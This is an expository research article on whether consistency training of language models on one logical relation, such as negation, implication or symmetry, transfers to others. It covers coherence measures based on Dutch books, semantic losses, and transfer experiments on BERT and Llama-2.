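# Does Consistency Training on Some Logical Relations Generalize to Others?

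## Logical consistency, consistency training and the kinds of transfer

A language model is logically consistent if its answers to logically related questions don't contradict each other. Models are often inconsistent. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) asked Meta's 2023 model Llama-2 70B "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" It answered "true" to both.

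Researchers try to remove such contradictions with consistency training, which is any training that rewards agreement among a model's own answers or penalizes disagreement. In practice, someone has to specify which questions belong together and how their answers should fit, so the training enforces only a few relations. It is an open question each time whether a model that has learned to respect one relation also respects others.

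Whether consistency training generalizes to other relations matters most where nobody knows the right answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) considers models that judge chess positions better than people do and models that forecast future events. Even without known answers, a tester can ask these models related questions and see whether all the answers could be true together. A good score on the trained relations is informative about the others if training makes a model's answers consistent in general, but much less so if it improves consistency only on the relations it covered.

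### Five relations

Here, a relation is a logical link between statements that constrains their answers, and a check tests one relation on a set of related questions. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature from 2019 onwards in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradict each other. However, five relations recur.

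*Negation* requires opposite answers to a statement and its denial. If "the shop is open" is true, "the shop is not open" is false. For tests that also allow the answer "unknown", *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) states that negation swaps true and false and leaves "unknown" unchanged.

A relation is *symmetric* if it holds in both directions. For example, if Anna is Ben's cousin, Ben is Anna's cousin. The usual example in language research is contradiction between sentences. If "the shop is closed" contradicts "the shop is open", the reverse is also true. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this symmetry for training in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*.

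*Implication* has the form "if A, then B", as in "if Rex is a dog, Rex is an animal". It rules out only answering "yes" to A and "no" to B, so a model that answers "no" to A can give either answer to B. Llama-2 70B also broke the implication that an animal is not a virus when it labelled "an albatross is a virus" as true.

*Reverse implication*, which logicians call the contrapositive, swaps and negates the two parts of the same rule: if Rex is not an animal, Rex is not a dog. The two forms are logically equivalent, but a language model receives different sentences for each, with a "not" in each of the reversed ones, and can get one form right and the other wrong. Calanzone and colleagues therefore score them separately.

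*Transitivity* means that a link from A to B and a link from B to C imply a link from A to C. If Anna was born before Ben and Ben before Clara, Anna was born before Clara. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li et al., 2025) cites a failure by the question-answering model Macaw, which answered "yes" to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but "no" to "Does a magpie have wings?"

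Coherence is a stronger requirement than any of these, because it means consistency across all logical and probabilistic relations at once, so that the answers fit one possible set of beliefs. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures it with an old method from probability theory. The paper treats a model's stated probabilities as betting prices and computes the profit that a bettor could guarantee whatever happens, which is zero if the probabilities are coherent. In one case, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a stock falling by up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to its rising by less than one, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The last number should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. Someone who bought a third of a unit of each separate bet and sold a third of a unit of the combined one would gain about 0.011 in every outcome.

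### Consistency is not accuracy

A model can be consistent and still be wrong about everything. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, imagine a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre. Its answers about the map never conflict. A model can also pass the negation check by answering "unknown" to both a statement and its negation, even when the given facts determine the answer. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" for 41.5% of the hypotheses whose truth or falsity the given premises determined.

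Perfect accuracy guarantees consistency, since true statements never contradict each other, but high accuracy does not. If a model answers 95% of plain questions and 95% of their negations correctly, none of its answer pairs conflict when the errors fall on the same items, but 10% conflict when the errors fall on different items.

What survives of the link is that contradictory answers cannot all be true, so a contradiction proves an error somewhere. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested how useful this is. The study asked seven recent models for the probability of an event and then, in separate calls, for the pieces from which probability theory builds the same number:

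$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Here X might be a factory closing, and z whether the newspaper that reported it is careful or careless. Each model's direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times further from the truth when the two routes gave very different answers than when they nearly agreed. Potash points out that part of this is arithmetic, because two numbers far apart cannot both be near the truth. Even when the two routes matched almost exactly, the direct answers were off by 0.2 to 0.4 in log-odds, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near even odds.

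More coherent models also tend to forecast more accurately. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by coherence and by forecasting accuracy and found a rank correlation of 0.91, although the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models and the accuracy scores hardly varied. The models differ in many respects, so the correlation does not show that making one model more consistent would make its answers truer.

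### How often current models break simple relations

The albatross answers come from an old model, but newer ones still make mistakes with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) inserted "not", "never" or a similar word into questions from six benchmarks. It then measured how often models repeated their earlier answers, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?", counting only questions they had first answered correctly. The rate ranged from 37% to 71% across eight models, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. Among the open models, repetition became more common as confidence in the original answer rose. These rates may overstate the trouble with negation in ordinary use, because people seldom ask such questions and a model that took "not" for a typing error would also repeat its answer.

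Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no questions with less room for misreading. They wrote 350 base questions and four reformulations of each, including contrapositives, double negations and harmless changes of phrasing. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. This score mixes accuracy with consistency, since a consistently wrong model would also fail. But the model got only 1.1% of the base questions wrong, so in at least 38.6% of cases it answered the base question correctly and then contradicted itself on a reformulation.

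Even before consistency training, a model can be consistent on one logical relation and inconsistent on another. GPT-5.4-mini kept to its answer on 98.7% of sentences in the passive voice but only 72.4% of contrapositives. At high reasoning effort, the larger GPT-5.4's score on families with stacked negations rose from 50% to 94%, but its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, because it kept answering "Cannot be determined" where an answer followed. Potash found a similar split between relations. All seven models gave probabilities for exhaustive alternatives that summed to almost exactly 1, yet Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro persistently contradicted themselves when a judgment had to pass through a hidden variable. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed within about two percentage points on average.

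Part of the reason may be that ordinary language model training scores one continuation in one context at a time. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) give the example of rewarding the word "alcohol" after "When driving, it is not safe to drink". This reward doesn't directly lower the probability of "alcohol" after "When driving, it is safe to drink". The connection between the two contexts has to emerge on its own, or someone has to add it.

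### How a rule becomes a training loss

Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss, so a rule must be expressed as a loss before training can enforce it. Calanzone and colleagues use the *semantic loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, computed from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

Take the rule "if it is a bird, it is an animal" and a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for "Is a sparrow a bird?" and only 0.2 for "Is a sparrow an animal?" The calculation treats the two answers as independent. The rule fails only if the first answer is "yes" and the second "no", and the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.28, and the loss is −ln 0.28, about 1.27. In general, with probabilities a and b for the two answers,

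$$L = -\ln\bigl(1 - a(1-b)\bigr)$$

The loss falls if b rises or a drops. Raising "animal" from 0.2 to 0.6 brings the loss to 0.45, and so does lowering "bird" from 0.9 to 0.45, although the first change corrects a mistake and the second makes a new one. Calanzone and colleagues avoid this problem in some of their training by adding the known truth of the "if" part, so that only the combination "yes, yes" counts for the sparrow. The starting loss is then −ln 0.18, about 1.71, and lowering the probability of "bird" increases it. But this method brings in facts from outside the model, so any gain that follows is partly the effect of learning those facts.

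The formula also has no term for negated questions. "Is a sparrow not an animal?" is a separate question with its own probability, and the loss is the same whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. Enforcing negation requires a second loss. If a model gives 0.9 to "an albatross is an organism" and 0.8 to "an albatross is not an organism", the probability that exactly one is true is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the loss is −ln 0.26 ≈ 1.35. When a model trained only on implication improves on negation, the improvement must happen because the same parameters produce the answers to both kinds of question.

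Li and colleagues build their loss from fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1 and "if A, then B" has the value b/a, capped at 1. The loss is the negative log of that value, which for the sparrow is ln(0.9/0.2), about 1.50. It reaches zero as soon as b is as large as a, whereas the semantic loss stays positive until the model gives no probability to A being true and B false.

### Counting violations

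An "if, then" rule holds trivially wherever the "if" part is false, so Li and colleagues define two rates. The global violation rate is the share of all cases that break the rule. The conditional violation rate is the same share among the cases where the "if" part holds.

Suppose a tester asks "Is it a bird?" and "Is it an animal?" about 1,000 things. The model answers "yes" to the bird question for 100 of them, and for 30 of those it denies that the thing is an animal. The global violation rate is 3% (30 of 1,000) and the conditional rate is 30% (30 of 100). After some training, the model calls only 20 things birds and breaks the rule for 6 of them. The global rate has fallen fivefold, to 0.6%, but the conditional rate is still 30%. Li and colleagues measured a large gap in BERT, an early language model, which violated the symmetry rule at a rate of 18.6% globally and 60.3% conditionally.

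Raw compliance rates are also hard to compare across relations, because guessing satisfies some relations more often than others. Three of the four possible pairs of answers satisfy an implication, so a model that guessed at random would comply 75% of the time, compared with 50% for negation. A score of 80% is therefore 5 points above chance for implication but 30 points above chance for negation. Richardson and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the score so that 0 means guessing and 1 means full compliance.

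Calanzone and colleagues report two versions of the conditional form. In the version they call self-consistency, the model's own answer decides whether the "if" part holds. In the other, which they call consistency, a database of facts decides, and the model is also penalized for ignorance. Only self-consistency is logical consistency in the sense of agreement among a model's answers.

### Kinds of transfer

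Gains from training can carry over to many kinds of new question. The table orders these roughly from near to far transfer, with examples for a model that has learned to answer consistently with "if it is a bird, it is an animal" for sparrows, gulls and owls.

| Kind of transfer | What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | The things in question | "Is a trout a fish?" and "Is a trout an animal?" |
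| New wording | The form of the question | "Would a biologist count an owl among the animals?" |
| New domain | The subject matter | "Is a lease a contract?" and "Is a lease an agreement?" |
| Longer chains | The number of steps | From "owl" through "bird" and "animal" to "living thing" |
| Different relation | The logical rule itself | "Is an owl an animal?" and "Is an owl not an animal?" |

The trained relation is the one that training enforces, and a held-out relation is one used only for testing. Cross-relation transfer is improvement on a held-out relation caused by training on another relation. Showing causation requires a comparison, at minimum with the model's score before training. A better control is the same model after an equal amount of some other training, because almost any additional training can change how readily a model answers "yes", and that alone changes the scores on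 several checks.

A gain from consistency training has two possible explanations. The training may have strengthened a *general disposition* to be consistent, perhaps because the model now answers all questions about owls from a single internal record. Or it may have installed a *specific patch* that fixes little beyond the trained pattern.

Testing on new facts hardly shows whether a model has learned a general disposition to be consistent or only a narrow patch. A patch can work as a template that accepts any animal's name, so both readings predict a gain, and only a model that had memorized its training pairs would show none. The predictions start to diverge with new wording, because a disposition should survive rephrasing, while a patch should weaken as the question moves away from the sentences used in training. The same is true of a new domain, although even a model with the disposition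 needs some knowledge of leases, for example, to answer questions about them consistently.

Chains are harder to interpret. A patch might fix every link and still leave the last answer inconsistent with the first, whereas a disposition should keep the two consistent. But consistency should probably decline somewhat with length in either case. If each link holds 95% of the time and the links fail independently, a chain of five links holds only about 77% of the time.

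The two explanations, a general disposition toward consistency and a narrow patch, differ most in what they predict for logical relations the model wasn't trained on. If the model has acquired a general disposition, its consistency on those relations should improve too, though perhaps by less. If training only produced a patch, consistency on them should stay the same or get worse. For example, a model that learned to respect implications by answering "yes" more often would also answer "yes" more often to negated questions, which could lead it to affirm both a statement and its negation.

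Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, takes an intermediate position. The paper sorts logical patterns by how many statements they relate, which is two for negation and three for transitivity. It predicts that training on patterns up to a given size should generalize to unseen cases of patterns up to that size, but not to larger patterns. Dragonevskiy's experiment fits this prediction poorly, since training improved a larger, untrained pattern in every run. But half the runs had also settled into uninformative answers, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

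Even a clear gain on a held-out relation would not by itself show that the model had learned a general disposition to be consistent. Some relations follow logically from others, so a model that satisfied the trained relations exactly would also have to satisfy any relations they entail.

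## Which relations follow from others by logic and probability

Perfect consistency on one relation sometimes guarantees consistency on another, but consistency on negation does not guarantee consistency on implication. Suppose that, for a sparrow, a model assigns probability 0.9 to "it is a bird", 0.1 to "it is not a bird", 0.2 to "it is an animal" and 0.8 to "it is not an animal". The probabilities of each statement and its negation sum to 1, so the model is perfectly consistent on negation. But every bird is an animal, so "it is an animal" must be at least as probable as "it is a bird", and the model gives it a much lower probability.

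A model can also be consistent on implication without being consistent on negation. If it gives 0.9 to all four statements, it satisfies P(bird) ≤ P(animal), yet it is 90% sure of both a statement and its denial. If training on one of these relations improves consistency on the other, logic alone cannot explain the improvement.

Together, though, negation and implication force the contrapositive:

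$$\begin{aligned}P(\text{not animal}) &= 1 - P(\text{animal}) && \text{(negation)}\\ &\le 1 - P(\text{bird}) = P(\text{not bird}) && \text{(implication, then negation)}\end{aligned}$$

An experiment that trains on both negation and implication and then tests contrapositives about the same animals is therefore a weak test of transfer, since exact success in training would guarantee the result. Real training leaves errors, which can add up. For example, if a model assigns 0.90 to "bird", 0.85 to "animal", 0.20 to "not animal" and 0.05 to "not bird", both negation pairs and the implication are each off by 0.05, but the contrapositive is off by 0.15.

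Whether one relation entails another can also depend on which questions the check includes. The transitivity rule that Li and colleagues enforce covers three labels for a pair of sentences, which are entails, contradicts and neutral. Under this rule, if A entails B and B contradicts C, then A contradicts C. If A is neutral towards B and B contradicts C, then A does not entail C. Suppose C is the same sentence as A, and the model holds that B contradicts A. If the model also held that A entails B, then A would contradict itself, and if it held that A is neutral towards B, then A would not entail itself. A model that follows the transitivity rule and accepts that every sentence entails itself must therefore answer that A contradicts B, which is the symmetry rule.

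So transitivity implies symmetry, but only if the triples include such repeats. When the three sentences in a triple are all different, a model can label one pair a contradiction and the reversed pair neutral without breaking the transitivity rule. Li and colleagues drew their triples from image captions, and symmetry remains a separate requirement for ordinary triples of that kind.

### How small errors add up along a chain

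If implication holds exactly on every link of a chain of any length, it also holds from the first statement to the last. For example, if P(owl) ≤ P(bird), P(bird) ≤ P(animal) and P(animal) ≤ P(living thing), then P(owl) ≤ P(living thing).

The guarantee weakens quickly if the check tolerates small errors. With a slack of 0.05 per link, a probability that starts at 0.90 can fall to 0.85 after one link, 0.50 after eight and 0.45 after nine. A model that answers "yes" when its probability is above one half would then answer "yes" to the first statement in the chain and "no" to the last, although every link passes the check.

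Some tests allow more slack than that. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds in some tolerance because forecasting models vary a little from run to run, even on the same question. It computes the profit that a trader could guarantee against the model's probabilities in a simulated market, and counts a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Near even odds, this permits a gap of just under 10 percentage points. The measure is stricter near certainty. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its denial score about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also 0.1 away from 1, score about 0.057. Even so, a belief can fall from 0.90 to 0.475 over five links (through 0.835, 0.755, 0.665 and 0.57), reversing the answer without any link reaching the threshold.

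A coherent reasoner can lose confidence at each step of an argument, however, when the rules are uncertain. Every owl is a bird by definition, but a rule such as "if the factory closes, the town shrinks" might be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the exact limit on this loss, which Patrick Suppes proved in 1966. If a statement's uncertainty is one minus its probability, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. A starting belief of 0.90 and five rules at 0.95 each allow a conclusion as low as 0.65, and some coherent set of beliefs reaches that limit.

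A premise adds less to the upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty when another premise can take its place. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the conclusion needs p and at least one of q and r. The uncertainty is 1/11 for p and 2/11 each for q and r. Adding these gives a limit of 5/11, but q and r count only half each because the conclusion can still hold if one of them is false, which lowers the limit to 3/11.

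Dragonevskiy combines the two sources of loss in a single bound. If each step has slack δ and relies on m further premises, each with uncertainty at most ε, then after n steps

$$1 - P_n \le (1 - P_0) + n(m\varepsilon + \delta)$$

If each step allows a slack of 0.05 and adds one premise held at 0.98, a belief that starts at 0.90 is only guaranteed to stay above 0.48 after six steps. A tester therefore needs to know how certain the rules are before calling any part of a drop an inconsistency.

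### Passing the checks without reasoning

Some answers pass a check whatever the question is about. Training that rewards only passing the check doesn't favor honest reasoning over these degenerate solutions. Paleka and colleagues use ten checks with conditions precise enough to work out which constant answers pass. The table shows which checks a model passes if it answers "yes" (probability 1), "no" (probability 0) or 50% to every question.

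| Check | Condition | All "yes" | All "no" | All 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | fails | fails | passes |
| Paraphrase (A and B mean the same) | P(A) = P(B) | passes | passes | passes |
| Consequence (A implies B) | P(A) ≤ P(B) | passes | passes | passes |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and 0 | passes | passes | passes |
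| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) and 1 | passes | passes | passes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | passes | passes | passes |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) P(B) + P(A given not B) (1 − P(B)) | passes | passes | passes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | fails | passes | fails |
| Conditional | P(A) P(B given A) = P(A and B) | passes | passes | fails |
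| Double conditional | P(A) P(B given A) P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | passes | passes | fails |

Always answering "no" passes nine of the ten checks, always answering "yes" passes eight, and always answering 50% passes seven. Six checks can be passed with any constant answer, so training on those six together would not rule out any constant answer. The only constant answer that passes the negation check is 50%, while the "but" check requires 0 and the conditional check requires 0 or 1. Combining negation with either of the other two therefore rules out all constant answers, which makes such a pair a better defence against them than the six permissive checks together.

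The rules that Li and colleagues enforce on sentence pairs have the same weakness. A model that labels every pair "neutral", or every pair "contradicts", violates neither symmetry nor transitivity. Their training also uses labelled examples, so giving every pair the same label raises the training loss.

Even when constant answers are ruled out, a model can pass all ten checks on unrelated questions without any knowledge of the world. It can treat every basic question as a fair coin flip and respond only to the form of the sentence: 0.5 for A and for "not A", 0.25 for "A and B", 0.75 for "A or B", and 0.5 for "B given A". Detecting this requires questions that are related in meaning. For example, "she wins gold and she wins a medal" is equivalent to "she wins gold", so the two should have the same probability, but this model gives 0.25 to the first and 0.5 to the second.

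A model can also answer as if one complete world were real, such as the one with every country at the North Pole, giving 0 or 1 according to what is true there. Dragonevskiy observed a milder version after training a seven-billion-parameter model. Its measured incoherence was close to zero, while its confidence on most questions was close to the maximum. Paleka and colleagues expect that it is difficult to pass a variety of checks without a consistent model of the world. That seems right for checks that depend on what the statements mean.

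### From ten checks to full coherence

All ten checks follow from a short list of requirements. The axioms of probability require that no probability is negative, that logical truths have probability 1, and that the probabilities of two incompatible statements add up to the probability of "one or the other". The "but" check includes the last requirement as a special case, because if A and B exclude each other, "B but not A" is just B. Applying that requirement to A and "not A" gives the negation check. If A implies B, then "A or B" means the same as B, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B but not A). Since no probability is negative, P(B) is at least P(A), which is the consequence check.

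The "but" check, the paraphrase check and certainty about logical truths together imply the negation, consequence, "and", "or" and "and-or" checks. If the conditional check also holds, applying it twice gives the double conditional check, and splitting A into the cases with and without B gives the expected evidence check.

These derivations assume that the requirements hold for all statements, including compound ones. An example in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) shows what goes wrong otherwise. A doctor believes that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three genes. Each gene is present in 60% of patients. If the doctor is right, every patient has at least one gene from each pair, so each of the three "or" statements has probability 1.

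The probabilities for any two of the genes are consistent. They fit a population in which 20% of patients have both genes, 40% have only the first and 40% have only the second, so each pair passes every check in the table that involves two statements. The double conditional also passes if the model gives probability 0 to a patient having all three. But no population fits the probabilities for all three genes. Every patient would have at least one gene from each pair, and therefore at least two of the three, so the average number per patient would be at least 2. Three genes at 60% each give an average of 1.8.

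### De Finetti's theorem

The betting method that Andrews and Sarkar apply to language models tests the whole set of answers at once. Bruno de Finetti showed in *La prévision* (1937) that a set of probabilities fits some probability distribution exactly when no combination of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a profit. A combination that does guarantee a profit is called a Dutch book.

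One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a probability distribution fits all the prices, every bet at those prices has an expected gain of zero under that distribution. Any combination of the bets then also has an expected gain of zero, so it cannot win in every case.

The other half is geometric. The list of answers can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per statement. Each possible world is also a point, with 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, and the coherent lists are exactly the weighted averages of these points. If a list lies outside the region they form, a plane separates it from that region, and the plane's slopes give the bettor's stake on each statement.

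The bettor buys a one-unit bet on each gene from the doctor at 0.6, paying 1.8, and sells the doctor a one-unit bet on each "or" statement at 1, receiving 3. The bettor starts 1.2 ahead. If the patient has two genes, the bettor pays out 3 on the "or" bets and collects 2 on the gene bets, keeping 0.2. The bettor also keeps 0.2 if the patient has one gene, and keeps 1.2 if the patient has none or all three.

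Dragonevskiy's paper restates a known result that the best guaranteed profit per unit of total stake equals the smallest change that makes the answers coherent, measured by the answer that has to move furthest. The doctor's six bets total six units, so the profit per unit is 0.2/6, or one thirtieth. Raising each gene to about 0.633 and lowering each "or" to about 0.967 makes the set coherent. These changes are little more than three percentage points each, so the error would be hard to notice in any one answer.

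Andrews and Sarkar find that the guaranteed profit increases when the events have richer logical relations to one another, as expected if more relations create more ways to be inconsistent. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a single calculation has an advantage over a list of separate checks because it covers everything the probability axioms imply for the given answers, so no further test of those answers could find a violation it missed. Asking another question could still reveal one, because its answer adds a new dimension to the calculation.

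None of this requires an actual bet or a loss of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that a person can decline to bet, and it raises a harder problem with treating all incoherence as a fault. Someone who cannot tell whether a complicated statement is a logical truth may sensibly give it a probability of 0.5. If the statement is a logical truth, that answer is incoherent, but guessing 0 or 1 would reflect the evidence less well. The same allowance seems fair for a model judging a theorem it cannot prove.

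### The cost of deciding coherence

The underlying decision problem, which computer scientists call *probabilistic satisfiability*, is to determine whether any probability distribution gives each statement in a list its assigned probability. George Boole posed it in 1854, and others have rediscovered it several times since, according to Finger.

Deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, which means that a correct solution is quick to verify but nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. Finger gives two reasons. If a list of probabilities for k statements is coherent, some distribution over at most k + 1 worlds matches it, and a checker can add up the probabilities of those worlds quickly. If every probability in the list is 1, the question becomes whether the statements can all be true together, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

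*On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* reports that the problem stays NP-hard even if each statement is an "or" of at most two simple claims, like the doctor's. Without probabilities, lists of such statements are easy to decide.

In practice, a tester can keep the calculation small. Andrews suggests starting from a set of basic outcomes and building the events out of them, so the logical links are known from the start. The work then grows modestly with the number of outcomes, but that number doubles with each independent yes-or-no statement, and twenty statements produce more than a million outcomes. Dragonevskiy instead suggests testing every group of statements up to a fixed size. This takes little computation, and larger groups can reveal more incoherence. In the doctor's case, the test catches the problem only when the groups are large enough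 to hold all three genes together.

Dragonevskiy also concludes that any system with limited computing power can be coherent only on groups of statements up to some size. This goes too far, because the theorem is about deciding whether given probabilities are coherent. A model can easily produce coherent probabilities by imagining a single world and looking up every answer there. A useful model must also respect separate pieces of evidence about many connected statements, and doing both is hard.

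### What a training loss leaves open

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) takes as an axiom that a rule's semantic loss is at least as large as that of anything it entails, given the same probabilities. Suppose training enforces a rule for the sparrow that combines implication with negation for both "bird" and "animal". If the loss falls to 0.1, the rule holds with probability of about 0.905. The contrapositive follows from the combined rule, so its loss on those four answers is also at most 0.1, even without training on it directly.

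Because the bound assumes the same probabilities, it covers only the four answers about the sparrow, in the wording used in training. The answers to the same four questions about a gull are four other numbers, and the axiom does not limit them. A loss also enforces nothing after training ends. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes the loss as a soft constraint, meaning a penalty that training weighs against its other goals, and contrasts it with methods that build the rule into the prediction step.

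Outside the cases that the loss covers, ordinary training may even make answers diverge. Dragonevskiy proves this for a simple case. Half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. Each writes in a preferred style 80% of the time and in the other's style 20%. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when asked in the first author's style and 0.2 when asked in the second's. These probabilities correctly predict the text, but as answers to users who merely happen to write in one style or the other, they differ by 0.6 when the paraphrase relation requires them to be equal. More text of the same kind would not help.

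A consistency loss therefore affects untrained questions only through the parameters they share with the trained ones. If a network stored a single probability for "a sparrow is an animal" and subtracted it from 1 to answer the negated question, its answers would be consistent under negation from the start, and every gain on implication would carry over to the contrapositive. Real networks share parameters without following such an exact rule, so how far a gain spreads can only be determined by measurement.

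## Language models trained on one relation and tested on another

A crossed experiment measures transfer between relations directly. Researchers train one copy of a model on relation A and another on relation B, then test both copies on both relations.

Li and colleagues ran part of this experiment on BERT in 2019, and Calanzone and colleagues ran a more complete version in 2025 on Llama-2 7B, a smaller version of the model that failed the albatross questions. Both papers report that training on one relation can help with others. Their detailed results support a weaker claim, because much of the apparent transfer comes from changes in which answers the models gave most often.

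### Symmetry and transitivity in BERT

Li and colleagues trained BERT to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It reached 90% and 84% accuracy on two large collections of labelled pairs, but its labels often conflicted with each other. Another model they tried made the kind of mistake they wanted to remove. It predicted that being on a train to Berlin entails travelling to Berlin, and that travelling to Berlin contradicts having lunch there, but it predicted no contradiction between being on the train and having lunch in Berlin.

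Their symmetry loss compares the probability of the label "contradicts" in the two directions. If c(P,H) is that probability when sentence P comes first and sentence H second, then

$$L_{\text{sym}} = |\ln c(P,H) - \ln c(H,P)|$$

If a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. The loss falls to zero if both probabilities become 0.8 or both become 0.2. The model can therefore minimize it by predicting contradiction in both directions or in neither.

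Li and colleagues added their consistency losses in stages. They first applied the symmetry loss to mirrored pairs, which are the labelled pairs with the two sentences swapped. They then also applied it to 100,000 unlabelled pairs of image captions. Finally, they added a transitivity loss on 100,000 caption triples. They tested every model on a separate set of 100,000 triples. As a control, they trained one model for a second round on the labelled pairs with no consistency loss. The table gives conditional violation rates, averaged over three runs, for models trained on all the labelled data.

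| Second round of training | Symmetry violations | Transitivity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only (control) | 59.7% | 15.2% |
| + symmetry loss on mirrored pairs | 28.1% | 11.6% |
| + symmetry loss on caption pairs | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| + transitivity loss on caption triples | 25.5% | 4.2% |

The symmetry loss alone cut transitivity violations from 15.2% to 6.3%, about four fifths of the reduction achieved with both losses. This reduction was not logically guaranteed, because a model could make consistent predictions on every reversed pair and still predict that A entails B and B entails C but not that A entails C. Accuracy on the labelled test sets stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the control. The experiment tests transfer in only one direction, because it includes no model trained on transitivity without symmetry.

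One set of results made Li and colleagues more cautious. As the share of labelled data grew from 1% to 100%, the models that trained only on mirrored pairs broke transitivity more often, 11.6% of the time instead of 9.1%. The paper concludes that training on one relation might not always benefit another. But the control models, which had no consistency loss at all, got worse by almost the same amount:

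| Share of labelled data | Control | Mirrored pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | 9.1% | 3.7 points |
| 5% | 13.7% | 10.5% | 3.2 points |
| 20% | 14.5% | 11.7% | 2.8 points |
| 100% | 15.2% | 11.6% | 3.6 points |

Symmetry training on mirrored pairs helped by about three points at every amount of data. The rise comes from the labelled training, which made the models somewhat more consistent on symmetry (violations fell from 75.0% to 59.7% in the control) but not on transitivity.

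The caption pairs helped only when there were enough labels. With 1% of the labels, transitivity violations were slightly higher with the pairs (9.8%) than without them (9.1%). With 20%, the pairs cut the rate from 11.7% to 5.8%. Part of the reason is probably the weight of the loss on these pairs. Li and colleagues set it at 0.00001 for the smallest amount of labelled data and raised it to 0.1 for the full amount. They chose the weights by accuracy alone and found that larger weights made the models less accurate.

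### The shift towards "neutral"

Transitivity violations fell most, from 11.6% to 6.3%, when caption pairs were added to the training data, but symmetry hardly improved at that step. The model did use the label "contradicts" much less often. It called about 32% of caption pairs contradictory in at least one direction in the control, 22% after training on mirrored pairs, and only 5% after training on caption pairs too. These shares come from dividing the global violation rate by the conditional rate. A model that rarely labels pairs contradictory has fewer chances to break a rule about contradictions, whether or not it has learned the rule.

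Li and colleagues published more detailed counts for one run of the model trained on both losses. Out of 100,000 caption pairs, it labelled 83,670 neutral, up from 60,473 before the consistency training. The number it labelled as contradictions fell from 18,679 to 4,685. The table below shows how the four parts of the transitivity rule changed. Its middle column is approximate because it comes from dividing rounded rates.

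| Rule | Triples where the rule applied | Violations where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| A entails B, B entails C, so A entails C | 4.4% → 1.3% | 16.0% → 15.1% |
| A entails B, B contradicts C, so A contradicts C | 3.6% → 0.4% | 49.6% → 46.5% |
| A is neutral to B, B entails C, so A does not contradict C | 13% → 11% | 9.0% → 1.8% |
| A is neutral to B, B contradicts C, so A does not entail C | 11% → 2% | 9.3% → 4.8% |

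The second rule, from the Berlin example, is that if A entails B and B contradicts C, then A contradicts C. The share of all triples that broke it fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, almost entirely because the model predicted that A entails B and B contradicts C for fewer triples. When it did make both predictions, it still failed to predict that A contradicts C in 46.5% of cases, almost as often as before.

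The last two rules improved much more, but each forbids only one label for the pair A and C, so a model can reduce violations by using that label less. The share of these pairs that the model labeled contradictions fell roughly fourfold, from 18.7% before the training to 4.6% afterwards, while violations of the third rule fell fivefold. Its use of "entails" fell from 20.8% to 11.6%, and violations of the fourth rule also fell by about half. A model that answered "neutral" more often, without learning any link between the three sentences, would show roughly the same gains.

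The results for the first two rules suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Those rules require a definite label for A and C, so a general drift towards "neutral" should have made a model break them more often. The conditional violation rates stayed level, so the model probably gave most of its definite labels to triples where those labels were consistent with each other.

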